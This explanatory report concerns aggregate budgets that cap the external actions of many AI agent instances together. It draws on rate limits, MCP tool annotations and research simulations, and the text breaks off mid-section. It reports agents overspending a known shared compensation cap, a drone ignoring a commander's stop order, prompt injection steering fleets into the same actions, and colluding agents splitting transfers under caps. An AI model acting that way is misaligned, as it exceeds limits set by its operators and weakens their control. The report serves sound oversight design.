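# Aggregate budgets on the external actions of AI systems: messages, transactions and code deployments

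## What is an aggregate budget on external actions?

An aggregate budget on external actions caps the combined number of actions that all running copies of an AI model may take in the outside world. The cap may be a total, such as 10,000 emails over the life of a project, or a rate, such as 10,000 emails a day. Per-agent limits, which are more common, cap each agent's actions separately, regardless of what the others do.

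A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it makes tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software (such as "send this email", with an address and a text). The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a model that works this way through a task of many steps. Many tool calls affect only the agent's own workspace, such as reading a file or testing code on a scratch copy. An external action changes something outside that workspace. It can be a message, as when a dental practice's agent emails a patient to move an appointment; a transaction, as when an accounts department's agent pays a supplier's invoice; or a code deployment, as when an online shop's agent releases a new version of the checkout page that customers then use.

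An aggregate budget should count only consequential actions, which are those whose effects on other people are large or hard to undo. Someone also has to decide what counts as one action, since an email to forty people could be counted as one message or forty.

A developer trains a model once, which produces a very large file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run thousands of copies of the model at once. These copies are called instances. When 3,000 customers of a phone company are chatting with its AI agent, 3,000 instances are running.

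### Where the idea comes from

Employers cannot inspect a new bookkeeper's motives. They rely on references, the threat of the law and, though this is rarely stated, the limited amount one person can do. In a working day, a bookkeeper can write perhaps a hundred letters or approve a few dozen payments. If some of the payments are crooked, the day's damage is limited to those few dozen, and a colleague can notice the next day. Monthly reconciliations, sample audits and probation periods all depend on people working at roughly that pace.

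A model that runs as thousands of copies has no such limit. Its motives, if it has any, are no easier to inspect than the bookkeeper's, and every copy shares them. A thousand bookkeepers are unlikely to all turn dishonest at once, but a thousand copies of a model may well make the same mistake within the same hour because they have the same weights and therefore the same flaws. An aggregate budget restores by rule the ceiling that a human workforce has by nature. Its main appeal is that people can set one without knowing whether the model is trustworthy, although the actions it permits can still be bad.

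### How much agents already do

The best public figures come from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service that stores a large part of the world's software. The relevant units are commits, which are saved changes to code, and pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project. Somebody then has to review each pull request.

GitHub had nearly 1 billion commits in 2025, according to *Octoverse*, its yearly statistical report. By April 2026 the pace was 275 million a week, according to a statement by GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. That is about fourteen times the 2025 average. Agents' share of the activity is clearer from pull requests. Agents opened about 4 million of these in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026, according to reporting by The Information cited in Wallstreetcn's *AI Agents Arrive,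 GitHub Is "Swamped"* (2026).

The next edition, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), published on October 28, has already superseded those numbers. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), the new edition puts agent-started pull requests in September 2026 at 110 million, roughly six times the March number. That is about 42 per second. The agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same six months. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that GitHub treats even these figures as a minimum, because it can count only the agents it detects.

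The commit figures need more care because they do not form one series. The 2026 report gives 34.3 billion commits for the twelve months to September 2026 and 12.9 billion for the twelve months before. Even the smaller figure is about thirteen times what GitHub had announced for 2025. GitHub also uses its terms inconsistently. A push is an upload that may contain several commits, but in *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, on GitHub's own blog, Williams used "pushes" for what the yearly report called commits. Nobody doubts that the number of commits has grown, but a budget set in commits would first need to specify which commits it counts.

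Most of this activity is also not yet deployment. A reviewer can reject a pull request, and a merged change may wait weeks before it reaches any user. Merged pull requests from people and agents together averaged 3.5 million a day over the year.

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks public GitHub projects, shows about 1.6 million pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in one week of autumn 2026. A single budget might have to cover activity on that scale. Thousands of unconnected users ran the instances that made these requests, and none of them had any reason to know the total.

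Sums of this size have effects that no single action has. In April, GitHub (2026) named agent-driven development as the main reason it had to plan for thirty times its existing scale. On August 17 traffic reached a new peak, one component failed to keep up, and much of the service was down for 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* describes a shortage of capacity, which software on users' machines made worse by retrying failed requests in a loop. One of the remedies was a set of "retry budgets", caps on repeat requests between GitHub's own services, which are a narrow kind of action budget. Mostly, though, GitHub has increased capacity. It added more than 3 million processor cores, and *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) presents a storage system that lets thousands of agents push to one project at once.

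### How it differs from caps on computing, money and permissions

A cap on computing power limits how much work an AI system does internally, which is a poor guide to its effects on the outside world. A model could use a week of a data centre's time to find a proof, save it to a file, and change nothing outside the machine. With very little computing, the same model could send a million people a one-sentence message falsely saying that their bank has failed, and some of them would move their savings within hours.

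Money is a better proxy, but only for actions that cost money. A spending cap will stop an agent from ordering too much stock, but not from deleting the customer database, which is free, or releasing a faulty update, which is nearly free. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict what they will use up, distinguishes an internal budget, the text a model generates while reasoning, from an external budget, the costs it commits in its surroundings, such as warehouse space or credit. This external budget still measures only costs, and it covers one agent at a time. The study also found that agents' estimates of their own consumption were systematically too optimistic, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own forecast for any running total.

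Permissions determine which kinds of action an agent may take, but not how often. An agent with permission to email customers can email all of them repeatedly. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a tutorial on rules for agents, starts from the problem that an agent with all the right permissions can still call the same tool thousands of times in a loop. A budget therefore supplements permissions. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, should probably have a budget of zero, which is equivalent to withholding permission.

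### Totals and rates

A limit on the total number of actions can be used up. In Microsoft's simplest example, an agent may make three tool calls, and the software refuses any more until a person changes the number. That number is stored in a policy file and has no effect unless the programmer writes code to check it. A rate limit renews each period, so a cap of 1,000 emails a day permits 365,000 in a year and never requires anyone to check what they contain.

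Engineers have two standard ways of enforcing a rate limit. A sliding window counts every action in the period just past. If the cap is 1,000 emails in any 24 hours, the count at 15:00 on Tuesday covers every email sent since 15:00 on Monday. The other method, a counter that resets at midnight, is easier to build, but it allows 1,000 emails at 23:59 and another 1,000 two minutes later.

A token bucket limits requests by requiring a token for each one. In Microsoft's example, the bucket holds up to three tokens and gains one per second, and each request uses one. If five requests arrive at once when the bucket is full, three are accepted and two are refused. One more can pass a second later. In general, a bucket that holds C tokens and gains r per second admits at most C + r × t actions in t seconds, so this one admits at most 63 in a minute. A token bucket allows short bursts, which suits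 agents because their work tends to come in bursts.

Microsoft recommends setting both a total and a rate. A total alone would let an agent use up a month's allowance in the first minute, while a rate alone would let a slow mistake continue indefinitely. However, both of Microsoft's examples are per-agent limits. If 5,000 instances each have a three-token bucket, they can send 15,000 requests at once, but if they share one bucket, they can send only three. The hard part of an aggregate budget is making the instances share it, since the arithmetic is no harder than for a per-agent limit.

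### Who has proposed such budgets

Two papers from 2026 come closest, and both use the name "irreversibility budget". *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposes one for military AI agents, as part of a larger scheme for keeping them under human command. Sahoo worries that a series of minor, authorised tool calls can add up to something that no commander can reverse. Each tool call therefore gets a score between 0 (fully reversible) and 1, and the system adds up the scores as the agent works. When the sum reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human re-authorises it. The agent must also present its planned tool calls in advance and project how much of the budget they will use, though *BAGEN*'s finding about optimistic estimates suggests that these projections may be too low.

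The aggregate part is a second limit, which applies to the total score across a whole formation. In Sahoo's worked example, eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing have a budget of 5.0 each and 25.0 together. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the shared limit can halt the group while every drone is still within its own budget. If every action scored 1, the scheme would simply count actions.

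The example is hypothetical, and the budget plays little part in it. An adversary feeds the drones false sensor data, and one drone keeps watching a nonexistent target after the commander tells it to stop. The remaining share of the budget falls from 98% to 71%, but a different measure, the gap between the drones' beliefs and the operator's, triggers the restrictions. The scenario shows where a budget would fit in a chain of command, but not how to set the scores or whether 25.0 is a sensible number.

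Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), both of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, made the other proposal in September, in *The Irreversibility Budget*. They would keep one running balance for all of an organisation's agents and deduct from it the loss each action is likely to leave after refunds, cancellations and repairs. An action that would overdraw the balance would not go ahead. They would top up the budget on a schedule, with short periods to contain bursts and longer ones to contain campaigns. They surveyed existing controls and found several that check one action or one task well, and quotas that cap a single known counter, but none that keeps a balance across agents for different kinds of action. Their evidence, which they describe as a feasibility study, comes mainly from a simulated fleet of purchasing agents.

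Neither proposal is for a bare count. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler reject one outright because a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract would each count as one action. A cap low enough to be safe for contracts would then be too low for drafts. This is a serious objection to a bare count. However, their alternative requires someone to estimate the loss from every kind of action beforehand, which they name as the main unsolved problem. A count is cruder, but anyone can check it.

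Few papers other than these two address the subject directly, and the term "action budget" can mislead because it often means only a limit on the number of steps in a test. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allows 20, 30 or 40 steps per task, while the human reference solutions took about ten. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash used all 20 steps in 89% of rounds, and when it had 40, it spent many of the extra steps rereading files. This result concerns the agent's efficiency, not how much it changes in the world. Mail services, stock exchanges and code platforms have limited the number of actions for longer, though most of them designed their first limits for people and simple scripts.

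## Why is a limit on each agent not enough?

If N agents may each take k actions, together they may take N × k. A limit of 20 emails a day per agent allows ten agents to send 200 emails a day and 3,000 agents to send 60,000. The total allowed rises every time someone starts another instance, and whoever set the limit may have no say in how many instances run.

An operator could divide a total limit evenly among its agents. If it can tolerate 1,000 emails a day and runs 1,000 agents, each agent could send one. This keeps the total within bounds, but on most days a few agents need to send dozens and the rest need to send none, so the rule blocks useful work while most of the allowance goes unused. If the operator instead sets each agent's limit by what a busy agent needs, the limits add up to far more than the total it can tolerate.

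### Limits that hold for each agent and fail for the group

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, measured this multiplication in software that checks agents' requests before they take effect. The software gives every request a risk score. It approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and rejects anything higher. A money transfer starts at 35. When an agent repeats the same transfer in quick succession, its third request gets 15 extra points and needs a person's approval, and its fourth gets 35 extra points and is rejected. Each agent therefore gets two approved transfers. When one, two, three and five agents shared an account, the software approved 2, 4, 6 and 10 transfers. The totals were the same whether the agents took turns or each finished before the next started.

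This follows from the rules, because the software keeps a separate counter for each agent. The experiment mainly confirms that the code works as designed. The counter works well on a single agent. In another of Fernandez's tests, one agent made 500 transfer requests and only two went through without human involvement, whereas a checker with no memory approved all 500. But if 250 agents made two requests each, all 500 would pass.

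Agents that coordinate gain nothing beyond their number, but an attacker who can register more agents needs no other advantage. Fernandez presents the linear growth as reassuring, yet estimates that 1,000 agents could make up to 3,000 high-risk requests before the software had blocked them all. A shared counter for each resource would help, although it would wrongly refuse some requests when many honest agents are busy at once. Fernandez leaves it to a future extension.

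Fernandez's agents were scripts, but Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran ten language models in a mock customer-service department. Five agents in different roles dealt in turn with the same customer over one quarter. Each agent could grant up to $20 in compensation on its own authority, and company policy capped the customer's total at $40. In 47 of 60 runs, several agents made payments that were individually permitted but together exceeded the cap. All ten models did this at least once. The average customer received $63 when the agents were under mild pressure to meet performance targets and $72 when the pressure was strong.

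The shared cap here was a written policy that the agents could look up, and they could also check what the customer had already received. In 69% of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment exceeded it already had the earlier total in its context. That agent acknowledged the cap in only one run. After Ma and colleagues changed the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs with one of the models exceeded the cap. Telling agents about a shared total seems to do little, so the software that releases the payment has to enforce the cap.

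### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

The fullest test of an enforced total is Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of their irreversibility budget. In it, fifty agents buy supplies for one company, each for its own product line. Each agent has its own rate limit and may spend up to $50,000 per order. The company will tolerate up to $250,000 of unrecoverable losses per trading day.

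The simulation divides the day into 1,000 ticks. In a normal tick, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, so the fleet proposes about 24 orders a day. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying immediately the sensible choice for every agent at once. For 50 ticks, each agent's chance rises to 5%, which adds about 125 proposals. A typical order is worth $15,000, and the company can later recover 75% of an order's value on average.

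With only the per-agent limits in force, every order was within the rules, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then added their ledger, a shared running balance. It charges each order 52% of its value and refuses any order that would take the balance past $250,000. The 52% is deliberately cautious, since the real loss exceeds it only one time in twenty. None of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, which puts the true failure rate below about 1.3%. Losses settled at 0.48 times the tolerance because the average loss is only 25% of an order's value, less than half of what the ledger charges.

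The gap widens as the fleet grows. Per-agent limits were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With the ledger, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance throughout. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler held the tolerance at $250,000 as they added agents, so the figure of 48 applies to a company that keeps adding agents without revisiting how much it can afford to lose, an easy mistake when another agent costs almost nothing. A company with twenty times as many purchasing agents might well be larger and able to bear larger losses. If its tolerance grew in proportion, losses would stay at about 2.4 times the tolerance.

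Dividing the tolerance equally among the agents would not make a per-agent limit workable here either. Each agent would get $5,000, but the ledger charges $7,800 for one typical order, so no agent could place one.

Another alternative is a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once losses reach the tolerance. When the breaker received loss data instantly, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When the data arrived 50 ticks late, as long as the burst of buying lasted, losses ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, reaches a general version of the same conclusion. Under its assumptions, no amount of detection can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

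Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated an attack in which someone who controls several agents tries to move $1.5 million by splitting the transfer into pieces below the $50,000 cap. The per-agent limits let the whole sum through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000, however small the pieces. At 52 cents on the dollar, that would use up nearly the whole budget and leave almost nothing for honest purchases. Also limiting each account holder (the party to which an action is charged) to 5% of the budget cut the stolen sum to $200,000. The company's overall limit held even against 40 colluding agents.

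The ledger can block legitimate orders. With the budget equal to the tolerance, all routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted did. Some of the refused orders were presumably good purchases, since the price really was rising. Once the budget was used up, routine orders stopped too, until the next period. A budget of half the tolerance still let 93% of routine orders through. A budget of twice the tolerance left more room for the burst of orders after the alert, but up to 33% of runs then exceeded the tolerance.

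Some refinements recovered part of the lost work. Allowing a human authority to approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored activity after the burst to 93%. This added $75,000 of exposure, though the records at least showed it as approved. When one workflow went rogue, a sub-budget of 60% of the total raised the neighbouring workflow's throughput from 48% to 89%. An attacker who spread a campaign over three periods still got 72% of it through, because the budget renewed each period. A second ledger covering the longer stretch either shut everything down or made no difference.

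The bookkeeping takes little time. Setting aside a charge and then confirming it took 2.6 millionths of a second, although this was in one machine's memory with no protection against crashes.

No company has run this system. The demand is simulated, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the prices using the same loss figures that the simulation then used, so the ledger started with better information than any real one would have. They acknowledge that this makes the safety results look better. They also note that the simulation never returns refunds to the budget, which overstates how much the system hinders honest work. The finding that per-agent limits fail is more reliable than the exact multiples, because it depends only on many agents having a common reason to act.

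### Why copies act together

The number of agents that act at once depends heavily on how often they have a common reason to act. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of sending a message in a given hour. If they act independently, they send about ten messages an hour in total and hardly ever more than twenty. If a single trigger sets them all off, and it occurs in one hour out of a hundred, the average is still ten an hour, but all 1,000 messages are sent in one hour and none in the other 99. No per-agent limit can distinguish the two cases, because each agent sends a message in about one hour out of a hundred in both.

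Instances of the same model tend to respond alike to the same input because they share weights. The match is imperfect because models choose their words partly at random. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put twelve open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 16 models and 301 people. Two instances of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions offered a reward only for answers that differed, the instances still matched 27% of the time and the people 4%.

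An operator therefore cannot rely on telling instances to act differently from one another. Models vary a lot, however. When rewarded for differing, instances of DeepSeek-R1 matched each other 11% of the time, and instances of Google's small Gemma 3 model 93%. Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, so newer models may do better. Pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time when they had no incentive to agree or differ, which suggests that using a mix of models would reduce the problem but not remove it.

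Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the mathematics of what remains. They take each agent's trading decision, subtract the part explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and ask how far the leftover parts move together. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's leftover part and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero. It does nothing to ρσ², which is the floor. For seven models facing 64 trading scenarios, Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of it.

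Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models were more strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that more accurate models agree more in their wrong answers. It also reports substantially more agreement between models from the same company, while Ross and colleagues found no significant effect, though they had only 21 pairs of models to compare.

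Agreement among AI agents can be useful, but it can also do harm when they share a mistake. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices stayed closer to true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent commentary falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline, although the agents were only as alike as before.

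Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for shared triggers in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. External actions made up 22% of all tool calls. Each agent took only a few, mostly near the end of its task, so no agent produced a burst alone. In τ-bench, the benchmark where agents handle customer requests, 165 tasks had been attempted at least three times. In those tasks, the external action depended far more on the task than on which agent attempted it. This is weak evidence of shared triggers, because agents given a task that calls for a refund will naturally issue refunds.

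The other benchmark, AgentDojo, plants instructions in material that agents read while they work on something else, an attack known as prompt injection. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler took 35 planted instructions, each of which appeared in at least 20 runs, and treated the agents that met the same instruction as a fleet. Although these agents had different jobs to do for their users, a planted instruction produced the same external effect in 84% of its fleet on average, and in 48% at the lowest. The categories of effect are broad (pay, refund, delete, update, send and create), so agents that sent quite different emails may count as having the same effect. Even so, an attacker who can place one instruction where many agents will read it can apparently get most of them to take the same kind of action.

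In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a 21-day contest, run by their own company, in which 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrency with real money. A separate agent managed each account under settings its owner chose, and all the agents ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Over the whole contest, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes of one another on 3,878 occasions, and the accounts' holdings grew more alike.

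Each of these agents could act only about once every five minutes, which is in effect a per-agent rate limit. Together, the 3,454 agents could still take roughly 690 actions a minute. Purchases peaked at 441 a minute, so the limit would not have stopped the rush.

Shared weights may not be the whole explanation. The contest offered only twelve tokens, so agents could easily have chosen the same one by chance, and human traders also rush to buy such tokens. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their context. These results are compatible if agents diverge when each has private information and converge when all read the same text. According to the survey, nobody has tested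 which tendency is stronger in live markets. An operator's agents will probably converge if they all watch one price feed or one inbox.

### Counting actions or pricing them

The ledger in these tests charges in dollars because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler reject a plain count. Only some of their results also apply to a plain count.

The results on sharing do carry over, because they don't depend on prices: separate limits add up to a total that grows with the fleet, a breaker that trips only after losses acts too late, and a common trigger sets off many agents at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do not report results for a cap on the number of orders, but its effect can be roughly estimated. At 52 cents on the dollar, the ledger's $250,000 covers about $480,000 of orders, or 32 of typical size. A shared cap of 30 orders a day would also have kept average losses to around half the tolerance,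 because nearly all the orders in that simulation are of the same kind and of moderate size.

The same cap does not stop the attacker. Thirty orders of $50,000 total $1.5 million, so the entire transfer fits within the count, whereas the priced ledger let through $459,000. To guarantee losing no more than $250,000 by counting alone, the company would have to allow only five orders a day, but its routine business needs about 24. This illustrates the paper's objection that a plain count is either unsafe or too strict to use.

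Their comparison of charging methods supports the same conclusion. They gave the fleet a mixture of refundable and final purchases and compared a ledger that charges by type with a flat cap on total dollar value. At the same level of safety, charging by type allowed 1.8 times as much useful spending as the flat cap, and 1.7 times as much as the best other pooled cap they tried. A plain count of actions would probably do no better than the flat cap, because it also ignores type. The advantage of charging by type shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike. For a fleet that does one sort of thing, such as sending appointment reminders, it may not be worth the effort.

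Wrong prices can also make a budget too loose or too tight. When colluding agents got final transfers labelled as refundable, the ledger undercharged them, up to $1.0 million went through, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. When the ledger charged half the correct price for every action, 32% of runs exceeded it. Charging four times the correct price was safe, but only 5% of the proposed spending went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring toward high prices, because people notice when work stops but may not notice when a budget is too loose.

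The most awkward failure occurs when losses move together. In this version of the simulation, the price alert also cut the share of an order's value that the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. Each dollar ordered during the burst then lost 75 cents on average, but the ledger still charged only 52, and 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance without any sign of it in the ledger. Raising the charge once the software detected the burst helped only if detection was almost immediate. With a five-tick delay, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a ten-tick delay was no better than never detecting the burst.

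None of these errors can make a plain count wrong, because it contains no estimate of loss and doesn't depend on how orders are labeled. But thirty orders would lose three times as much when recovery collapses, and the count would still be thirty. Something similar could easily happen outside a simulation, because fifty agents that all bought the same goods on the same alert may later all try to return them at once.

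## Which actions can be counted?

A plain count needs no estimate of loss, but the actions must be countable. An appointment email from a dental practice's agent is easy to count. It is a separate event, because at any moment the agent either has or has not sent it. It passes through a mail server that someone controls, where software can refuse it before it reaches the patient. Its unit is stable, since rewording the email does not turn it into two. It also leaves from the practice's account, which identifies the account holder whose budget it counts against.

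Many actions fail at least one of these five conditions. An agent that continuously adjusts a building's heating produces no separate events to add up. If an action crosses no controlled boundary, nobody records it. If software detects an action only afterwards, the resulting log is no more useful than the late circuit breaker in the purchasing simulation. If the unit of counting changes, a cap of 1,000 permits different amounts of activity on different days. If nobody can tell whose action it was, the total may be right, but the operator does not know which agents to stop.

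### Messages, transactions and code deployments

Messages, transactions and code deployments are usually separate events that cross a controlled boundary. Their totals depend heavily on the unit used to count them, as three invented examples show.

| Action | Total in each possible unit |
|---|---|
| An agent sends one notice to 40 addresses, one of which is a mailing list with 500 members | 1 message, 40 recipients, 539 people |
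| An agent orders 10,000 shares at $50 each, and the exchange fills the order in 25 parts | 1 order, 25 executions, $500,000 |
| An agent changes an online shop's checkout page | 60 commits, 9 merges, 1 release, 200,000 customers |

Counting recipients measures the effect of a message better than counting messages, and Microsoft's mail service limits recipients. But a mailing list appears as a single address on the sender's server, and a public post has no list of recipients. It can also be hard to attribute a message to the right party. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking service Jira, warns that when agents connect with an API token (a password for software), its logs may show a service account instead of the individual user. The total is still correct, but a limit for each person would not work.

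A budget on trades has to be applied to orders, because a trade can't be refused once it has been made. The exchange may fill an order in several parts, and an order to buy at the market price has no exact value until it is filled. An operator that wants to cap value must therefore count an estimate against the budget or require orders to state a maximum price. Counting the number of orders avoids the estimate, but a cancelled order then counts as much as a very large one. Payments have similar problems, since one file sent to a bank can contain payments to 300 suppliers, and one approved subscription can produce a charge every month.

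Whether anyone can count a payment also depends on how it is made. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted payment tools by how much they do without a person. The tools came from a census of software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP programs that offer tools to agents are called servers. Some payment servers only display past payments, and some create a payment link that a person then has to use. Others pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, which can count the payment and refuse it. The most autonomous can send cryptocurrency directly. No company handles these transfers, so only the software that holds the signing key can stop them. Stein found 47 public servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

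Commits are the worst unit for counting code deployments, because a programmer can save the same change as one commit or as sixty, and a commit is not yet a deployment. Releases are better, but they are not always distinct events. Some companies release automatically after every merge. Others release to 1% of users and later change a setting to include the rest, so the step that affects the most people is not a release. The number of users is easy to estimate for a web page but not for a library, which is code that other programmers build into their own products.

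A release often mixes the work of people and agents, which makes it hard to decide whether to count it against the budget. A strict rule would count every release that contains any agent-written change. But if agents wrote 40% of merged changes, spread at random, 99% of releases with nine merges would contain at least one, so the rule would in effect cap all releases. Counting only the releases that an agent triggers is simpler, but it misses an agent's faulty code whenever a person triggers the release.

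### Four hard cases

An agent that advises a company's treasurer to move its deposits to another bank has taken no external action, because the treasurer makes the transfer and the bank records it as a customer's decision. The operator could count how often its agents give such advice, but not how often people follow it. This omission hardly matters with one treasurer, who still works at a human pace. It matters more if a chatbot gives a million savers the same advice on the same afternoon, which would also count as zero external actions.

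An email that an agent drafts and a person approves is easier to count, because it still passes through the mail server. A budget should probably include it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls it sampled, so exempting supervised actions could exempt most tool calls. That figure is an upper bound, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approval can also be a formality, since more than 40% of sessions among experienced Claude Code users ran with every action approved in advance.

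Clicks in a browser are separate events, but a click alone doesn't show what it did. Clicking "Next page" and clicking "Place order" can be the same tool call with different screen coordinates. The shop can count the order, but it may not be able to tell an agent from a human customer. GitHub doesn't have to tell them apart because, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*, its caps on creating content include actions on the website as well as requests from software. This works for a cap on one account, but it would not give the total for one AI model, because the count also includes people's clicks.

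Scripts cause the most trouble for counting in practice, because coding agents do most of their work by running commands. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In a larger version of the data on the project's website (SyFI's *TraceLab*), 73.4% of tool calls were "execute command", 10.4% were file edits, and 9.3% were file reads and searches. A command might list the contents of a folder or email ten thousand customers. The researchers removed the text of the commands to protect privacy, so nobody can work out from the public data what share of commands changed anything outside the developer's machine.

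Reading the commands helps only partly, because one command can do several things. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents that speed up code for graphics chips, sorted tool calls by searching their names and arguments for patterns, and the categories overlapped wherever one command did two things. An ordinary request can also cover many actions. GitHub's service for large files handles 100 files per request by default, so its limit of 3,000 requests a minute allows 300,000 files a minute. Composio, which connects agents to other companies' apps, offers tools designed to make many calls in a single workflow.

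An operator can count a script's actions where their effects arrive. If one script sends ten thousand emails, the mail server still receives ten thousand. This works only if all the script's external actions pass through a point where the operator counts them. The Agentic AI Foundation describes such a set-up at GitHub, where agents' MCP server is read-only and anything that writes goes through a separate job with its own permissions. An operator could count writes at that job without interpreting any commands.

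Instructions to another agent are easy to count twice or not at all. Suppose a travel company's agent asks a hotel's agent to hold 30 rooms. The travel company sees one message and the hotel sees 30 bookings. If only messages count against the travel company's budget, it has made 30 bookings but used one unit. If both companies count the bookings, their totals add up to 60. Within one company, the sensible rule is to count only the final effect, against the budget of whoever started the chain. To make that possible, the instruction has to carry an identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what is new in the July revision of the standard, includes a convention for passing such identifiers. Following it is optional, and Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' agents into one session.

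### Marks, points and permission groups

MCP lets a tool's author describe the tool with four marks, known as annotations:

- *Read-only* means that the tool does not modify its environment.
- *Destructive* means that its changes may delete or overwrite things, where other tools only add.
- *Idempotent* means that repeating the same call is safe.
- *Open-world* means that the tool deals with outside parties.

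By default, the standard treats a tool without marks as destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the world. The July revision lists no change to these defaults. According to a March post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers have no marks, and the programs that connect to them vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

None of the four marks means "external action". A web search is open-world but changes nothing, while deleting a scratch file is destructive but stays inside the workspace. Sending an email can't be undone, but the tool's author could reasonably mark it as not destructive because it only adds something. The closest match is a tool marked as open-world and not read-only, but that would miss an agent changing salaries in a company's own payroll system if the tool's author treats the system as closed.

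The marks can also be false. A server can mark a tool read-only even though it deletes the user's files. *Model Context Protocol's Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, therefore warns against using marks from an untrusted server to decide whether to use a tool. The maintainers add that anything that depends on a mark being true needs enforcement elsewhere, such as network controls or a sandbox. A budget that uses the marks to count actions depends on them being true. An operator could use the marks only on tools it wrote or reviewed itself, and count every call to any other tool against the budget. This would overcount actions, but a false mark on one of those other tools would not keep its calls out of the count.

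A fixed mark doesn't help with a tool that can run any command, because the same mark has to cover both listing a folder and sending ten thousand emails. An MCP interest group is considering marks that software would compute at run time, and marks on a tool's response. Run-time marks could make scripts easier to classify. A mark on the response would arrive too late to refuse the action, but the operator could still use the mark to correct the total.

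Since July, every MCP request over the web has had to carry standard headers for the method and name, so software between the agent and the tool can count calls by tool name without reading their contents. But one intended email can appear as two requests. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the agent's software has to send the request again under a new number, even though the first request may already have sent the email. A request is also repeated when a tool needs more information, because the tool returns a question and the agent's software sends the original request again with the answer. Replies now show whether a call is complete or needs more input, which makes it possible to avoid double counting after a question but not after a broken connection.

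GitHub classifies each request itself instead of relying on a tool author's description. Most requests that only read data count as one point, and most that create, change or delete something count as five. The limit for GitHub's main programming interface is 900 points a minute, enough for 900 reads or 180 writes. The same point values apply to its other interface, GraphQL, where the limit is 2,000 points a minute. GitHub also generally allows no more than 80 content-creating requests a minute and 500 an hour.

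These points are a working example of weights, but a very coarse one. Under the general rule, correcting a typo in a comment uses as many points as merging a change into a project that millions of people use. Some requests have other point values, which GitHub does not publish. GitHub's stated aims are to prevent abuse and keep the service available, so there is no reason to expect the point values to track harm to anyone else.

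*Atlassian's Supported tools* sorts tools more finely, into groups such as read, write, search, delete and manage. A budget could weight each group differently. But in a preview version of the service, Atlassian lets agents look up operations in a large catalogue and run any of them through a single tool named "execute". Anyone who counts by tool name would see only "execute", although Atlassian can see which operation ran.

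### How much of what agents do is action?

Published estimates range from under 1% to 65%. Most of the spread comes from what each study counted.

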